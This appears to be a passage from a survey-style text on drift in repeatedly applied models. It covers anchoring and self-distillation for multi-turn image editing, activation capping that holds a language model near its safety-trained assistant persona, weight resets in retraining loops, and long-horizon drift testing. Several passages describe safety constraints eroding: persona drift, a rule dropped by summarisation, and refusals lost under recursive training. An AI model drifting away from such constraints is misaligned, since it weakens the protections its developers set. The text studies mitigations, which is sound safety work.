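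In image editing, the original picture can serve as the anchor. Dao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFlow*, use a generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. Their method first runs the process backwards to find the path that would rebuild the original. While generating the edited picture, it blends two directions at each step:

V_edit = V_source + α × (V_target − V_source)

V_source leads back to the original and V_target leads towards the requested edit. If α is 0, the original comes back unchanged, and if α is 1, nothing ties the edit to the original. A mask can also confine the edit to part of the picture.

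On 700 single edits with the generator FLUX.1-dev, anchoring preserved the background much better but made the edits follow the request less closely.

| Method | Background similarity (maximum 1) | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0.65 | 1.28 |
| Anchor | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Anchor and mask | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The only evidence Dao and colleagues give for a series of edits is example pictures. After each edit, their method replaces the anchor with the path that produced the latest picture, so the next edit preserves any unwanted change from the last one. Small changes can still add up, as they can with a check that compares only neighbouring versions.

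Another approach is to train the editor to handle its own imperfect output, which places the constraint in the weights. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) had an editor repeatedly follow the instruction "Make everything unchanged" to produce slightly damaged pictures. They then trained it on two tasks: leaving a damaged picture as it was, and editing a damaged picture as a teacher model would edit the clean original. The clean original serves as an anchor only during training.

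Three open editors were tested on 100 sessions of ten edits each. A session counted as collapsed after two visibly degraded pictures in a row.

| Editor | All ten edits succeeded, before → after training | Collapsed, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3% → 44% | 55% → 2% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 15% → 52% | 61% → 3% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 12% → 38% | 25% → 4% |

Scores on single edits hardly changed. Two commercial editors did better still. GPT-Image-2 completed 96% of sessions and Nano Banana Pro completed 91%, and neither collapsed, so severe degradation over ten edits is avoidable. The test could still miss slower changes, because the judge compared each picture with the previous one, not the original.

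Both training tasks, editing pictures and leaving them unchanged, were necessary. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen only to leave pictures unchanged, it completed no sessions, and 80% of sessions collapsed, a higher share than before training. Qwen completed 49% of sessions after training only on editing, but it altered things it should have left alone.

### Steering activations and resetting weights

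A model can also drift away from the assistant persona that safety training gave it. Lu and colleagues propose a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum for how assistant-like the model's internal state must be. If h is the model's activation at some layer and v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, the method replaces h with

h + max(0, τ − h·v) × v

Here h·v is the activation's position along the axis and τ is the minimum. If h·v is below τ, the method raises it to τ; otherwise the activation stays the same. Lu and colleagues calculated v and τ in advance from a large set of responses, so a drifting conversation can't change them. They set τ near the typical value for ordinary assistant replies. They found that the method helped only when it acted on several layers at once.

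Capping protects tendencies held in the weights when the conversation would otherwise weaken them. But it may interfere with legitimate role-play, such as when a novelist wants the model to write as a ghost or a demon. It also can't restore a company's rule that a summary has dropped.

If the loop includes retraining, the weights also need a fixed reference point. Restarting each cycle from the initial weights provides one and protects whatever constraints those weights contain. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, this mostly stopped traits from growing. Restarting doesn't remove traits from the training data, however, so the data can still carry them into the next cycle.

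Resetting the weights also discards what the model learned in earlier rounds. A developer could keep those gains by training the initial model in each round on all the data collected so far, but the amount of training grows quickly. If every round adds the same amount of data, ten rounds require training on 55 rounds' worth of data (1 + 2 + … + 10) instead of ten.

### How to test for drift

A single-step test can rank systems in the wrong order for use over many steps. Zhao and colleagues trained three open editors. Initially, FireRed had the best score on single edits but the highest collapse rate over ten edits, while FLUX.2 had the worst score and the lowest collapse rate. Three editors are too few to suggest a general pattern.

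A test for drift should run for as many steps as the system will run in use, and compare outputs with the original as well as with each other. At several points, it should check something specific, such as whether a leaflet still states the maximum dose.

Including runs from unsafe states in the test also lets the tester estimate both rates in the two-state loop and check whether they stay constant. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.04, the formula predicts that 18% of texts will be unsafe after 50 steps from a safe start, and 26% from an unsafe one. A tester who measures these rates early on and then finds that 35% of texts are unsafe at step 50 from a safe start can conclude that the rates have probably changed during the run.

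Even if 300 rewrites of safe texts produce no unsafe text, the true rate of unsafe rewrites could still be about 1% per step. Over a long run, that rate can make a large share of the texts unsafe.

Success can also fall over a long run without any drift. An editor that gets each edit right 95% of the time would complete only about 60% of ten-edit sessions without an error. To detect drift, the tester needs to check whether later edits fail more often than earlier ones. Before training, Qwen succeeded on about 99% of edits in the first three turns but only about 66% in the next two, among sessions that had succeeded until then. Part of this decline could come from differences in the edits requested at each turn.

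Control runs help identify why a constraint fails. Chen tested the same forbidden request with the rule visible, compacted, absent and pinned, which separates the effect of losing the rule from the model's default behaviour. For image-editing models, an instruction to leave the image unchanged serves as a similar control.

### When change is wanted

An anchor can also preserve something that ought to change. A pinned spending limit of $100 is wrong once the company raises the limit to $200, and an editor tied too closely to the original photograph can't turn day into night. One older method, which Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, copies nearly unchanged pixels back from the previous picture. It raised Qwen's success rate over five mostly local edits from 24% to 49%, but it can do little when a user asks for new lighting, because almost every pixel has to change. A good test therefore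 also checks that wanted changes still happen, as Chen did with the allowed requests.

One compromise is to let the anchor move only after a test. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the improved editor replaced its teacher only if it did well enough on separate editing sessions. Qwen completed 44% of ten-edit sessions when the teacher could be replaced and 19% when it couldn't. A similar test between updates might have stopped the loss of refusals in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' recursive training, but only if the test included harmful requests.
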